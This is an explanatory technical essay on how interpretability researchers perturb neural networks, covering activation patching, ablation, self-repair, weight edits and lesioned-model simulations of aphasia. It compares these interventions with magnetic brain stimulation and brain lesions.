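### One prompt and its corrupted twin

In the name-completion task described earlier, the prompt mentions Mary once and John twice and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is Mary. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes John the right answer. Researchers call the original prompt clean and the changed one corrupted. They subtract the model's score for John from its score for Mary, so the difference is positive when Mary scores higher.

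Suppose this difference equals twice the activation of one unit plus a contribution from the rest of the network. On the clean prompt, the unit's activation is 3 and the rest contributes −2, for a total of +4. On the corrupted prompt, the activation is 1 and the rest contributes −6, for a total of −4. The operations then give these results:

| Operation | Prompt | Value written in | Score difference | Change |
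|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | – | +4 | – |
| Clamping to 5 | Clean | 5 | +8 | +4 |
| Mean ablation | Clean | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Patching from the corrupted run | Clean | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Zero ablation | Clean | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| None | Corrupted | – | −4 | – |
| Patching from the clean run | Corrupted | 3 | 0 | +4 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls patching from the corrupted run into the clean one "noising". This tests necessity, meaning here whether the model needs the unit's usual value to prefer Mary. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one is "denoising", and it tests sufficiency, meaning whether that value alone is enough to restore the preference. In this example the two totals are 8 apart and a patch moves the total by 4, so the unit accounts for half of the difference between the prompts.

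To find out where in the network a computation happens, researchers repeat the procedure at many places and compare the effects. Dahiya and Blondin did this at four words of the prompt, using random vectors of the same length as the originals. In the finished model, which started from +3.790, the changes were as follows:

| Word whose activations they replaced | Change |
|---|---|
| Mary | −9.063 |
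| First "John" | +2.079 |
| The word after the first "John" | −4.450 |
| Second "John" | −4.126 |

The word after the first "John" was meant as a control, but replacing its activations with random vectors did slightly more damage than replacing those of the second "John". Either that word carries information about the name before it, or random vectors disrupt the model at any position. A large effect alone therefore doesn't show that a position does something specific to the task.

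Mean ablation has an advantage for testing what happens without a part's contribution, because a value from another prompt can bring in another name that competes with the right one. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this by averaging over many pairs of names. Their results show that removing a part can improve performance. When they replaced the final-word output of attention heads that they had selected early in training, the right name gained 0.180 to 0.804 on the repeated one in the four models they tested.

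### When necessity and sufficiency come apart

Noising and denoising gave changes of the same size in the invented example because the contributions add up. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements in which the contributions do not add up. Suppose that parts A and B both feed into part C, which produces the answer.

If C needs both A and B, noising either one destroys the answer, and denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, noising A alone does nothing, because B still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. Using only noising will therefore miss parts that can stand in for each other, and using only denoising will miss parts that work only in combination.

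Denoising can also recover most of the clean run's behavior while revealing little about the patched part. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes an experiment on a small Mamba model, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. The researchers patched the state at the answer position, with only one block of the network left to run. This recovered 97.5% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs on one task and 98.4% on another, even though the rest of the sequence was still corrupted. Recovery was so high because the state at that stage already contains the results of nearly all the earlier computation.

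*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining evidence that patching a set of parts restores the behaviour, that ablating those parts destroys it, that a simpler replacement preserves it, and that the results hold on new examples.

All of these tests measure a part's contribution to an output the researcher chose in advance, such as the preference for Mary. A complexity index instead measures how the whole system responds. One unit might change the preference for Mary by 4 through a direct connection to the output and affect nothing else. Another might disturb hundreds of units in different ways without changing which name wins. Patching would rank the first unit far above the second, and a complexity index would reverse that order.

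### Why the replacement value matters

The unit in the example appears to be worth 2, 4 or 6, depending on the value the experimenter writes in. This problem also arises in practice. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that swapping the names in a prompt and adding noise to its token embeddings identified different attention heads. Miller and colleagues (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier papers on circuits, which are sets of parts that supposedly carry out a task. No two papers used the same settings, and the scores for how well a circuit explained the model's behaviour depended heavily on those settings, including the replacement value.

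The choice of replacement value still affects results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments, but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and repeats the experiments with means. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested four replacement values on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Ordinary ablation of one part at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with values from other prompts, 0.699 with matched random numbers and 0.753 with means.

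Recent work gives a clearer account of why the results differ. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a single block of a network, that

$$\text{change from patching} = \beta\,\delta, \qquad \text{change from ablation} = -\beta\,\alpha.$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly the part affects the outcome, $\delta$ is the difference between its values in the two runs, and $\alpha$ is its value in the current run. In the example, $\beta$ is 2, $\delta$ is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, which gives −4 for patching and −6 for zero ablation. Either effect can be large when the other is small. A unit with an activation of 100 on both prompts would seem irrelevant under patching but vital under zero ablation.

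Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacement values on one scale. They take a pair of opposite prompts and define the dose of a value $v$ as

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the activations on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the other prompt's activation minus the current one's. The dose is +1 if nothing changes, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the other prompt's value. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0, patching a dose of −1 and zero ablation a dose of −2.

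The dose of an ablation depends on the activations, so the experimenter doesn't choose it. If the activations on the two prompts were 2.1 and 1.9, zero ablation would have a dose of −20.

Such large doses are off-distribution, meaning they put the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for interpreting reward models, calls zero ablation off-distribution by construction. Patching inserts realistic values, but their combination with the rest of the network's activity may still be unnatural. In the example, an activation of 1 normally occurs only when the rest of the network contributes −6, but noising combines it with a contribution of −2.

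A magnetic pulse is hardly natural either, since it makes many neurons fire at once, so an off-distribution state does not by itself rule out replacing activations as an artificial pulse. The more serious problem is that replacement is harder to control. An experimenter can set the strength of an injected vector and raise it gradually, whereas the size of an ablation varies from one input to the next.

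### Self-repair

Ablation often does less damage than expected, because later layers make up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with values from 15 other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer.

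In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more, and some late MLP layers that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. Dropout could not explain this compensation, because the researchers had trained the model without it. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the final output alone would show only about 30% of layer 18's effect.

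Ahmad and colleagues tested whether self-repair happens because idle parts of a model detect damage and switch on. In four models that judged whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the judgment. They then changed the signal in these neurons step by step and measured what 81 later neurons and directions contributed. If a backup part switched on when the signal was lost, its contribution should have stayed flat and then jumped.

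Within the natural range of activations, the contributions instead followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of those. A negative slope means the unit counteracts the main signal. In Gemma, for example, one unit opposed the verdict in the intact model, with a contribution of −2.1, which rose to +3.9 as the researchers reversed the signal more strongly. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. This is good evidence against a switch, although it comes from one task and one position in the text.

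Opposition of this kind is common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, which is a strong effect in a space of thousands of dimensions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

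They also varied how much of one layer's contribution the next layer received, from nothing to double the usual amount. The next layer's output opposed the contribution more strongly as this amount increased. When the contribution was removed entirely, some layers added a vector pointing in the same direction as the missing contribution, which looks just like repair.

This result matters for injection as well as ablation. The next layer almost completely cancels a push along some directions, so an injected vector that lies along them will disappear at once. This may partly explain the damping that Hahami and colleagues saw.

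The straight-line rule probably does not cover all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten attention heads, one after another, from a model with 410 million parameters. As more heads were removed, some later "backup" heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so. But when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected later ones, the backup heads hardly changed. Their response seems to depend on longer routes through the network.

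*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared block ablations in a vision model with a control, random changes of the same size in the same place. Compensation depended on what the block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance. The response to an ablation therefore partly reflects the content removed, whereas a pulse should carry no content.

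### Is a one-step ablation a virtual lesion?

The best argument for using ablation as the artificial pulse rests on the idea that TMS works as a virtual lesion. A pulse to the visual cortex can stop a person from seeing an image, and removing part of a network for one step can similarly stop it from completing a task. This ablation can be local, transient and direct. In a single run, it is identical to a shift, as is a one-step clamp.

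The comparison can be tested by asking what each operation does to parts in different states:

- **An idle part.** If an activation is already 0, zero ablation does nothing, whereas a magnetic pulse can make a resting hand twitch.
- **A busy part.** Zero ablation changes an activation of 30 ten times as much as an activation of 3, whereas Romero and colleagues found a lower peak of activity after pulses to busy neurons than after pulses to quieter ones.
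- **The first effect.** Zero ablation can only remove activity, so it cannot reproduce the burst with which the response to a pulse usually starts.

One-step ablation fails all three tests. It can reproduce what a pulse does to behaviour, but it reaches that result in a different way.

Mean ablation also causes a problem when responses are averaged. It adds $m - a$ to each activation $a$, where $m$ is the average activation, and these additions average exactly zero over the inputs used to calculate $m$. Averaging the responses over many inputs, as the PCI procedure averages over many pulses, would therefore cancel any part of the response proportional to the addition.

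Like any hard setting, an ablation that lasts longer than one step also stops the ablated part from responding to its inputs. In the brain model of Momi and colleagues, signals returning from the rest of the brain drove the later part of the response to TMS. A region held at a fixed value could not have responded to those signals. This matters less within one forward pass of a transformer, because no signal returns to an earlier layer of the same token.

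### Temporary and permanent inactivation in animals

Neuroscientists have found that inferring a brain region's function from what happens without it can be misleading. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports an accidental discovery that Bence Ölveczky and his colleagues published in 2015. They had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern, then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into a part of the motor cortex involved in moving the paw. The rats could no longer do the task, which suggested that they needed this region.

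One injection accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex, so the researchers destroyed the region completely with a toxin. Ten days later, the rat could perform the task, even though temporarily inactivating the region had disrupted performance.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a possible explanation from experiments on songbirds. Silencing one region of the forebrain disrupted behaviour by disturbing activity in a second region downstream. The behaviour recovered once the second region had adjusted its activity, even though the first region was still missing. Consistent with this, *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, which discusses the auditory cortex, notes that impairments are often worst soon after inactivation and that performance can keep changing for a long time.

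Recovery can also depend on a backup. *Methods matter* describes two brain structures, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements, so they fit the arrangement in which C needs only A or B. Permanently destroying one impairs these movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment.

Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, said in The Scientist's article *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that the 2015 work was unusually explicit in showing how an acute manipulation of one part of the brain can produce effects at a distance. These effects make it harder to work out what the manipulated part does, but they are what PCI measures, since the index depends on how a local disturbance affects the rest of the cortex.

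An artificial network with fixed weights cannot recover over several days. Its self-repair happens within a single run, and the thousandth run after an ablation gives the same result as the first. However long an ablation lasts, it resembles the muscimol injection in this respect, unless someone trains the network further. Like the rat, a network that fails after an ablation may have lost an essential part, or the loss may have disturbed later layers that could have learned to work without that part.

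### Removing the J-space from Claude

The ablations most closely connected to consciousness research come from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens, the averaged tool mentioned earlier, to find a direction in the residual stream for every token in the model's vocabulary. Activity along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. About 25 of its directions are typically active at once.

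The first experiment used replacement to test what the J-space does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Replacing the activity along the "spider" direction with activity along the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6.

They then used clamping to trace the route of such effects. They split the model's representation of each unspoken concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping only the part outside changed the answer in 28% of trials. When they also clamped the relevant J-space activity to its undisturbed values, this fell to 6%, so most of the effect had travelled through the J-space. Clamping suits this kind of tracing, much as cutting connections did in the brain model of Momi and colleagues.

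To ablate the J-space more fully, Gurnee and colleagues followed these steps:

1. At each token and each layer in a chosen band, find the ten most active J-space directions.
2. Leave out any that stand for tokens the model was about to produce, so that the ablation affects its reasoning and not simply its choice of words.
3. Set the residual stream's component along each remaining direction to zero.
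4. Let the run continue.

The ablation had three strengths, which differed in how many layers it covered. Even the strongest barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or grammar, or finding answers in a text. However, it reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

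In another experiment, the researchers asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. Ablating the J-space in a narrower band of layers left their writing fluent but made it detached and mechanical. Disturbances of the same size in other directions had little effect. This is weak evidence about experience, because the same thing happened when the models described an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The ablation seems to remove a way of writing about anyone's experience.

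This ablation covers every token and many layers, and targets directions for what they represent, so it is clearly not a pulse. It might be an artificial counterpart to sleep or anaesthesia, the conditions in which PCI is low. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop global neuronal workspace theory, doubt this in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, although they regard the J-space as a striking parallel to the brain's workspace. They point out that Claude has none of the brain-stem and molecular mechanisms that keep animals awake, so the ablation cannot switch them off as sleep or a coma does. They also note that a transformer has little self-sustaining activity, so it cannot reproduce the patterns of spontaneous brain activity that sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disrupt.

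The model's behaviour supports their doubt. A person under anaesthesia does not interact at all, whereas Anthropic says in its summary of the work that Claude still interacted normally without its J-space but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

The impairments can also be specific. In one test that Dehaene and Naccache describe, Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name it or avoid naming it. Ablating the concept's direction in the early layers of the J-space hardly affected naming, but when Claude was supposed to avoid the name, it failed about five times as often. They compare this with the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back automatic responses. The ablation therefore looks more like damage to a particular ability than a loss of consciousness.

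Their doubt is about the state of being conscious. They are more receptive to the idea that the J-space supports access to particular contents. In preliminary tests, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting a word from an earlier one when other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent. In humans and other animals, learning to link two events across a gap appears to require conscious access.

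## Jittering, zeroing and rewriting weights

Injection, clamping and ablation change a network's activations but not its weights. An experimenter can also change the weights, by multiplying them by random numbers (weight jitter), setting some of them to zero, or overwriting them. The nearest equivalents in the brain are a stroke, which destroys connections between neurons, and learning, which alters their strength, and neither seems much like a magnetic pulse. But a weight affects a network only through the activations it helps to compute, so every weight change is also an activation change, which can be worked out with a little algebra.

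### Every weight change is an activation change

In matrix form, a layer's weighted sums are $y = Wx + b$, where $x$ contains the incoming activations, $W$ the weights and $b$ the biases. If an experimenter changes $W$ to $W + D$, the result is

$$(W + D)x + b = (Wx + b) + Dx.$$

The output changes by exactly $Dx$, however large $D$ is. Adding the vector $Dx$ at the same place, without changing the weights, would have the same effect on everything downstream.

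However, $Dx$ depends on the current incoming activity, $x$. It doubles if $x$ doubles, and it is zero if $x$ is zero. It also recurs, because a transformer uses the same weights at every token and on every forward pass. Until someone restores the weights, each use adds a $Dx$ calculated from the new $x$.

The simplest weight change has the form $D = uv^{\top}$, and every weight change is a sum of changes of this form. Since $Dx = u\,(v \cdot x)$, the edit injects activity along a fixed direction $u$, with a strength that depends on how much of the pattern $v$ is present in the incoming activity $x$. If $v \cdot x$ is 3 at one token, 0 at the next and −1 at the one after, the same edit adds $3u$, then nothing, then $-u$.

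Zeroing a unit's outgoing weights has the same effect on the rest of the network as zero-ablating the unit at every token of every input. If a unit with an activation of 3 feeds two others through weights of 0.5 and −2, it contributes 1.5 and −6, and either edit reduces both contributions to zero. Zeroing the outgoing weights leaves the unit's own activation at 3, however, so a recording of that unit would show no change. Zeroing the incoming weights may not silence the unit, because its bias can still keep it active.

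A constant injection is equivalent to a change of bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to put several ways of controlling language models into one formula:

$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b.$$

Here $h$ is the input to a layer, $\Delta h$ is the change in its output, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of the two edits. Steering, which adds the same vector at every token, changes only the bias. LoRA, a way of training a model further with fewer computing resources, changes only the weights, using a small number of edits of the form $uv^{\top}$. Ordinary further training, called fine-tuning, can change both. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a bias change has 4,096 adjustable numbers and a full weight change has almost 17 million. The extra numbers let the effect of a weight change depend on the layer's input, unlike the effect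 of a bias change.

### Two units, worked through

A network of two units is enough to show how these edits differ over time. At each step, unit 1 keeps half of its value and receives an input of 1. Unit 2 keeps half of its own value and receives 0.4 times the value of unit 1:

$$a_{t+1} = 0.5\,a_t + 1, \qquad b_{t+1} = 0.5\,b_t + 0.4\,a_t.$$

Left alone, unit 1 settles at 2 and unit 2 at 1.6. The table shows how far each edit moves unit 2 from 1.6.

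| Edit | Steps 1 to 4 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to unit 1 once | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | Fades to 0 |
| Raise the connection from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 | Settles at 0.8 |
| Clamp unit 1 at 3 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 | Settles at 0.8 |
| Add 0.4 to unit 2 at every step | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 | Settles at 0.8 |
| Raise the connection to 0.6 for one step | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | Fades to 0 |
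| Add 0.4 to unit 2 once | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | Fades to 0 |

The response to the single pulse rises, lingers and fades. Unit 2 stays at 0.4 for a second step because unit 1 is still 0.5 above its resting value and passes on another 0.2, replacing the half that unit 2 has lost.

Raising the connection weight by 0.2 adds $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ to unit 2 at every step, so unit 2 moves to a new resting value and stays there. Someone recording only unit 2 could not distinguish this from clamping unit 1 or from a constant injection into unit 2.

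The three lasting edits produce different results once the input changes. The next table shows the deviation at which unit 2 settles for three inputs to unit 1.

| Lasting edit | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the connection to 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Clamp unit 1 at 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Add 0.4 to unit 2 at every step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The effect of the weight change grows with the activity passing through the connection. The clamp tends to do the opposite, because it holds unit 1 at 3 whether its activity would otherwise have been higher or lower. The constant injection has the same effect every time.

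When the input is 0, both units rest at 0. Raising the connection then has no effect, because 0.6 times 0 is 0. Adding 1 to unit 1 evokes the same 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 as before. A magnetic pulse is more like adding 1 to the unit, because it can make a resting hand twitch. Strengthening the connections of neurons that are not firing would do nothing until they fired.

Large models contain silent parts too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many blocks of units, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. OLMoE, an open model, uses 8 of 64. Changing one expert's weights has no direct effect on tokens that the model sends to other experts, so an experimenter could rewrite it completely and see no response on most tokens.

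### Where the equivalence fails

Injecting $Dx$ matches a weight change exactly at the output of the matrix that changed. Matching it from somewhere else is harder, because the injected vector has to pass through other calculations first. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how close the match can be for the gated layers that most current language models use for their ordinary units. Such a layer has three weight matrices, called gate, up and down:

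$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear rule and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let $a_g = W_g h$ and $a_u = W_u h$, and let $m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u$ be the vector that the down matrix receives. A small push $\Delta h$ to the layer's input changes its output by approximately

$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big].$$

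Small changes to the three matrices change the output by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big].$$

The brackets have the same form, except that the first multiplies fixed matrices by changed inputs and the second multiplies changed matrices by fixed inputs. The term $(\Delta W_d)\,m$ has no counterpart in the first expression, because the layer applies the down matrix last. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering before the layer cannot account for this term, but adding a vector after the layer can.

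For one input, some push before the layer might still produce the same output as the weight change, but the experimenter would have to calculate a new push for every input. Suppose a layer has a single unit, all three weights equal to 1, and a rule $\phi$ that leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its output for a positive input $h$ is $h^2$. When $h$ is 2, raising the down weight by 10% changes the output from 4 to 4.4, and adding 0.1 to the input changes it to 4.41. When $h$ is 10, the same weight change raises the output from 100 to 110, but adding 0.1 to the input raises it only to about 102. Matching the weight change would take a push of about 0.49.

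The residual connection creates another difference. Adila and colleagues consider a block that turns $x$ into $x + F(x)$, where $F$ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Changing the weights on $F$ leaves the plain $x$ untouched, whereas steering after the block acts on the sum. Suppose that three edits all raise the output for $x = 1$ from 2 to 3:

| Edit | Output for $x = 1$ | Output for $x = -1$ |
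|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 |
| Double the weight on $F$ | 3 | −1 |
| Multiply the block's output by 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Add 1 to the block's output | 3 | 0 |

For the negative input, $F$ is inactive and the weight change again has no effect. The second edit is the kind of steering that Adila and colleagues study, in which the added vector is a trained function of the current activations. Such steering can do most of what fine-tuning does. Steering after each block came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training only 0.04% as many parameters. Training weights and steering together raised the maximum performance by up to 3.8%, as expected if each can do something the other cannot. These results do not apply to a fixed vector, which cannot adapt to the current activations.

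Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes by increasing the strength of each in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The models' preference for a target concept rose in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. Their ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer was highest with almost no intervention and fell as the strength increased in either direction. The curves were similar for all three methods. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving the region they occupy on ordinary inputs, but they assume that such a region exists and fit curves to the results without measuring the distance from it. The similar curves don't show that the methods are equivalent, because the researchers designed all the edits to promote the same concepts. Still, the results suggest that a strong weight change can push a network off-distribution,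 as a strong injection can.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting a path across it. The paper also lists reversibility as a criterion for comparing methods, and rates fine-tuning as hard to reverse. That rating is fair for a company that has retrained and deployed a model, but it matters less in an experiment, where researchers can restore the original weights exactly if they kept a copy.

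Restoring the weights still leaves traces of the change in the stored keys and values. If an experimenter changes a weight halfway through a text, the earlier tokens keep keys and values from the old weights. If the experimenter then restores the weight, the tokens processed in between keep keys and values from the altered one. Software that recalculates every token on each pass would give different numbers in both cases, so a report of a temporary weight change has to state whether the software stored keys and values or recalculated them.

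### Imitating a stroke with jittered weights

The largest experiments with weight jitter come from research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke. Doctors test for it by asking people to name pictures, and the errors fall into several types. Someone shown a butterfly might say "moth", which is a semantic error, or "buttercup", which is a formal error because it is similar only in sound. "Dragonfly" is a mixed error because it is similar in both meaning and sound. "Table" is an unrelated error, an invented word such as "flitterfly" is a neologism, and some people give no name at all.

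Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to reproduce the errors of 278 stroke survivors. They used LLaVA 1.6, a model with 13 billion parameters that answers questions about images, and damaged only its language part, which has 40 layers. Each test had the following steps:

1. Choose one of the 40 layers.
2. Choose at random between 10% and 100% of the 5,120 dimensions of the layer's residual stream.
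3. Multiply every weight attached to those dimensions by $1 + \varepsilon$, drawing a separate $\varepsilon$ for each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 1.1 and 2.0.
4. Show the model the 158 pictures that it had named correctly before the damage, out of 175 in a standard test.
5. Sort the answers into the seven categories with a trained classifier, and scale the counts up to 175.

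Ten proportions, ten noise levels and 40 layers gave 4,000 settings. The researchers ran each with 50 random draws, for 200,000 runs in total.

The model's performance declined in an orderly way, from 96.5% of the pictures named correctly at the mildest setting to 0.6% at the most severe. Semantic errors appeared at moderate levels of damage, and neologisms and missing answers took over at higher ones. Damage to the first layer left 20% of answers correct on average, compared with 72% for the last. This may be because a disturbance in an early layer has more layers in which to spread. But *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the early layers were more robust than the others, using a very similar model and the same kind of noise. The reason for the disagreement is unclear.

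For 97.8% of patients, at least one run matched the patient's error counts in six or more of the seven categories, to within the variation that patients show when they take the test twice. That figure takes the best of a very large number of runs. When Yang and colleagues took the median over the 50 random draws at each patient's best setting, the share fell to 55.8%. Five runs picked at random already matched 34.9% of patients. So the damaged model can produce errors in human proportions, but a good part of the 97.8% figure is due to the size of the search.

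LLaVA rarely made formal errors. Even in the most susceptible layer, they made up about 8% of answers, compared with 38% in the patients who made them most. The model produces pieces of written text and has no stage that assembles sounds, so it is unlikely to confuse words that sound alike.

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients and the damaged LLaVA had trouble with the same pictures, which is a harder test than matching overall proportions. They predicted that if LLaVA can't process sounds, its errors of meaning should occur on the same pictures as the patients', but its errors of sound should not. In data from 88 patients, the rank correlation across pictures was 0.50 for correct answers and 0.32 to 0.44 for five kinds of error. It was close to zero for formal errors and for neologisms unlike the target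 word.

The pattern fits the prediction, but the fit depends on the software. When the researchers tested four smaller models with a second program, only one or two categories matched. The original model did just as badly with that program, so the difference came from the program rather than the models' size. The patients' most common error on a picture also never matched the model's, except where both mostly gave no answer.

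In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, the same group (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to infer the damage from the damaged model's answers, estimating the layer, the proportion of units and the noise level. It estimated the proportion and the noise level reasonably well, but could only narrow the layer down to a range of nearby layers. Applying the estimated settings to a fresh copy of the model still reproduced the original pattern of errors in 81.4% of cases. Some of these cases were easy because one in eleven of the settings altered no units.

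Damage in different layers can therefore produce much the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because neighbouring layers have overlapping functions. This is a reason to record activations when studying an evoked response, since the answers alone would not show differences between perturbations.

Fridriksson and colleagues also compared the damaged LLaVA model with brain scans. They trained a statistical model on stroke patients to predict from a person's errors which of 24 brain regions were damaged. They then gave it LLaVA's errors and compared the predicted damage with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's. The prediction matched these patients better than it matched five random patients in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

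This is weak evidence that the artificial damage resembles a stroke. The average gain in correlation was only 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. More importantly, the statistical model would predict the same brain damage for the same errors, whatever happened inside LLaVA to produce them. If the statistical model works at all for humans, that prediction should resemble the damage in patients who make those errors. Yang and colleagues are more cautious about their own matches, and state that matching outputs do not imply that the mechanisms match.

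### Noise, zeros and scrambled weights

In their study of individual pictures, Yang and colleagues in South Carolina give three reasons for adding noise instead of setting weights or activations to zero. They argue that noise keeps the statistical structure of the weights while making signals less clear, much like the weakened connections in psychologist Gary Dell's influential theory of aphasic naming. They add that they can increase noise gradually, whereas zeroing activations tends to cause sudden failure, and that they can apply noise to one layer at a time.

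The last reason applies equally to zeroing. The first can be checked with the relation $Dx$. Suppose that the terms in each weighted sum have irregular signs, so that they partly cancel. If an experimenter jitters a fraction $p$ of the weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output stays the same and the edit adds random numbers about $\sigma\sqrt{p}$ times the output's typical size. If the experimenter instead sets a random fraction $s$ of the weights to zero, the average output shrinks to $1 - s$ of its original value, with random deviations of about $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$:

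| Edit to one weight matrix | Original output kept, on average | Size of the random part |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter 10% of the weights, $\sigma = 1.1$ | 100% | 35% |
| Jitter all the weights, $\sigma = 2.0$ | 100% | 200% |
| Zero 25% of the weights | 75% | 43% |
| Zero 50% of the weights | 50% | 50% |
| Zero all the weights | 0% | 0% |

Jitter therefore doesn't weaken connections on average. It obscures the signal with noise, whereas zeroing removes the signal. The noise in these experiments was also strong. With $\sigma = 1.1$, about 18% of the affected weights change sign, and with $\sigma = 2.0$ about 31% do. Jitter with $\sigma = 2.0$ has the same average and spread as deleting 80% of the affected weights and multiplying the rest by five. The mild settings were mild because they affected few units, and an experimenter can also make zeroing gradual by varying how many units it affects.

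Noise did match patients better than zeroing in a direct comparison. In a supplement to their first study, Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of model damage with data from 81 patients. Noise matched at least six of the seven categories for 80.7% of patients, while two versions of zeroing did so for 56.2% and 54.2%. The three methods matched all seven categories for 36.5%, 26.5% and 6.7% of patients, respectively. Another table in the supplement gives higher figures for the six-category test, but noise ranks first there too.

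Deleting weights and replacing them with zeros should give the same results, since $D = -W$ for the affected weights in both cases. Yet one of these versions of zeroing matched all seven categories four times as often as the other. The researchers used six random draws for one and nine for the other, and the code may also have differed. Noise also had an advantage in the search, because its strength is an extra setting to vary. The comparison is therefore only modest evidence that noise is the better model of a stroke.

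Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They took five language models with about a billion parameters each and zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer. Another language model then checked for symptoms of aphasia in the damaged models' answers and in 6,000 samples of human language, most of them from people with aphasia. All the symptoms they looked for appeared in the damaged models, but in very different proportions and combinations from those in humans.

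The choice of edit probably does not explain the whole disagreement. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with their average instead of setting them to zero. They compared overall patterns of symptoms, whereas Yang and colleagues searched for the best run for each patient. The two studies also used different tasks and models.

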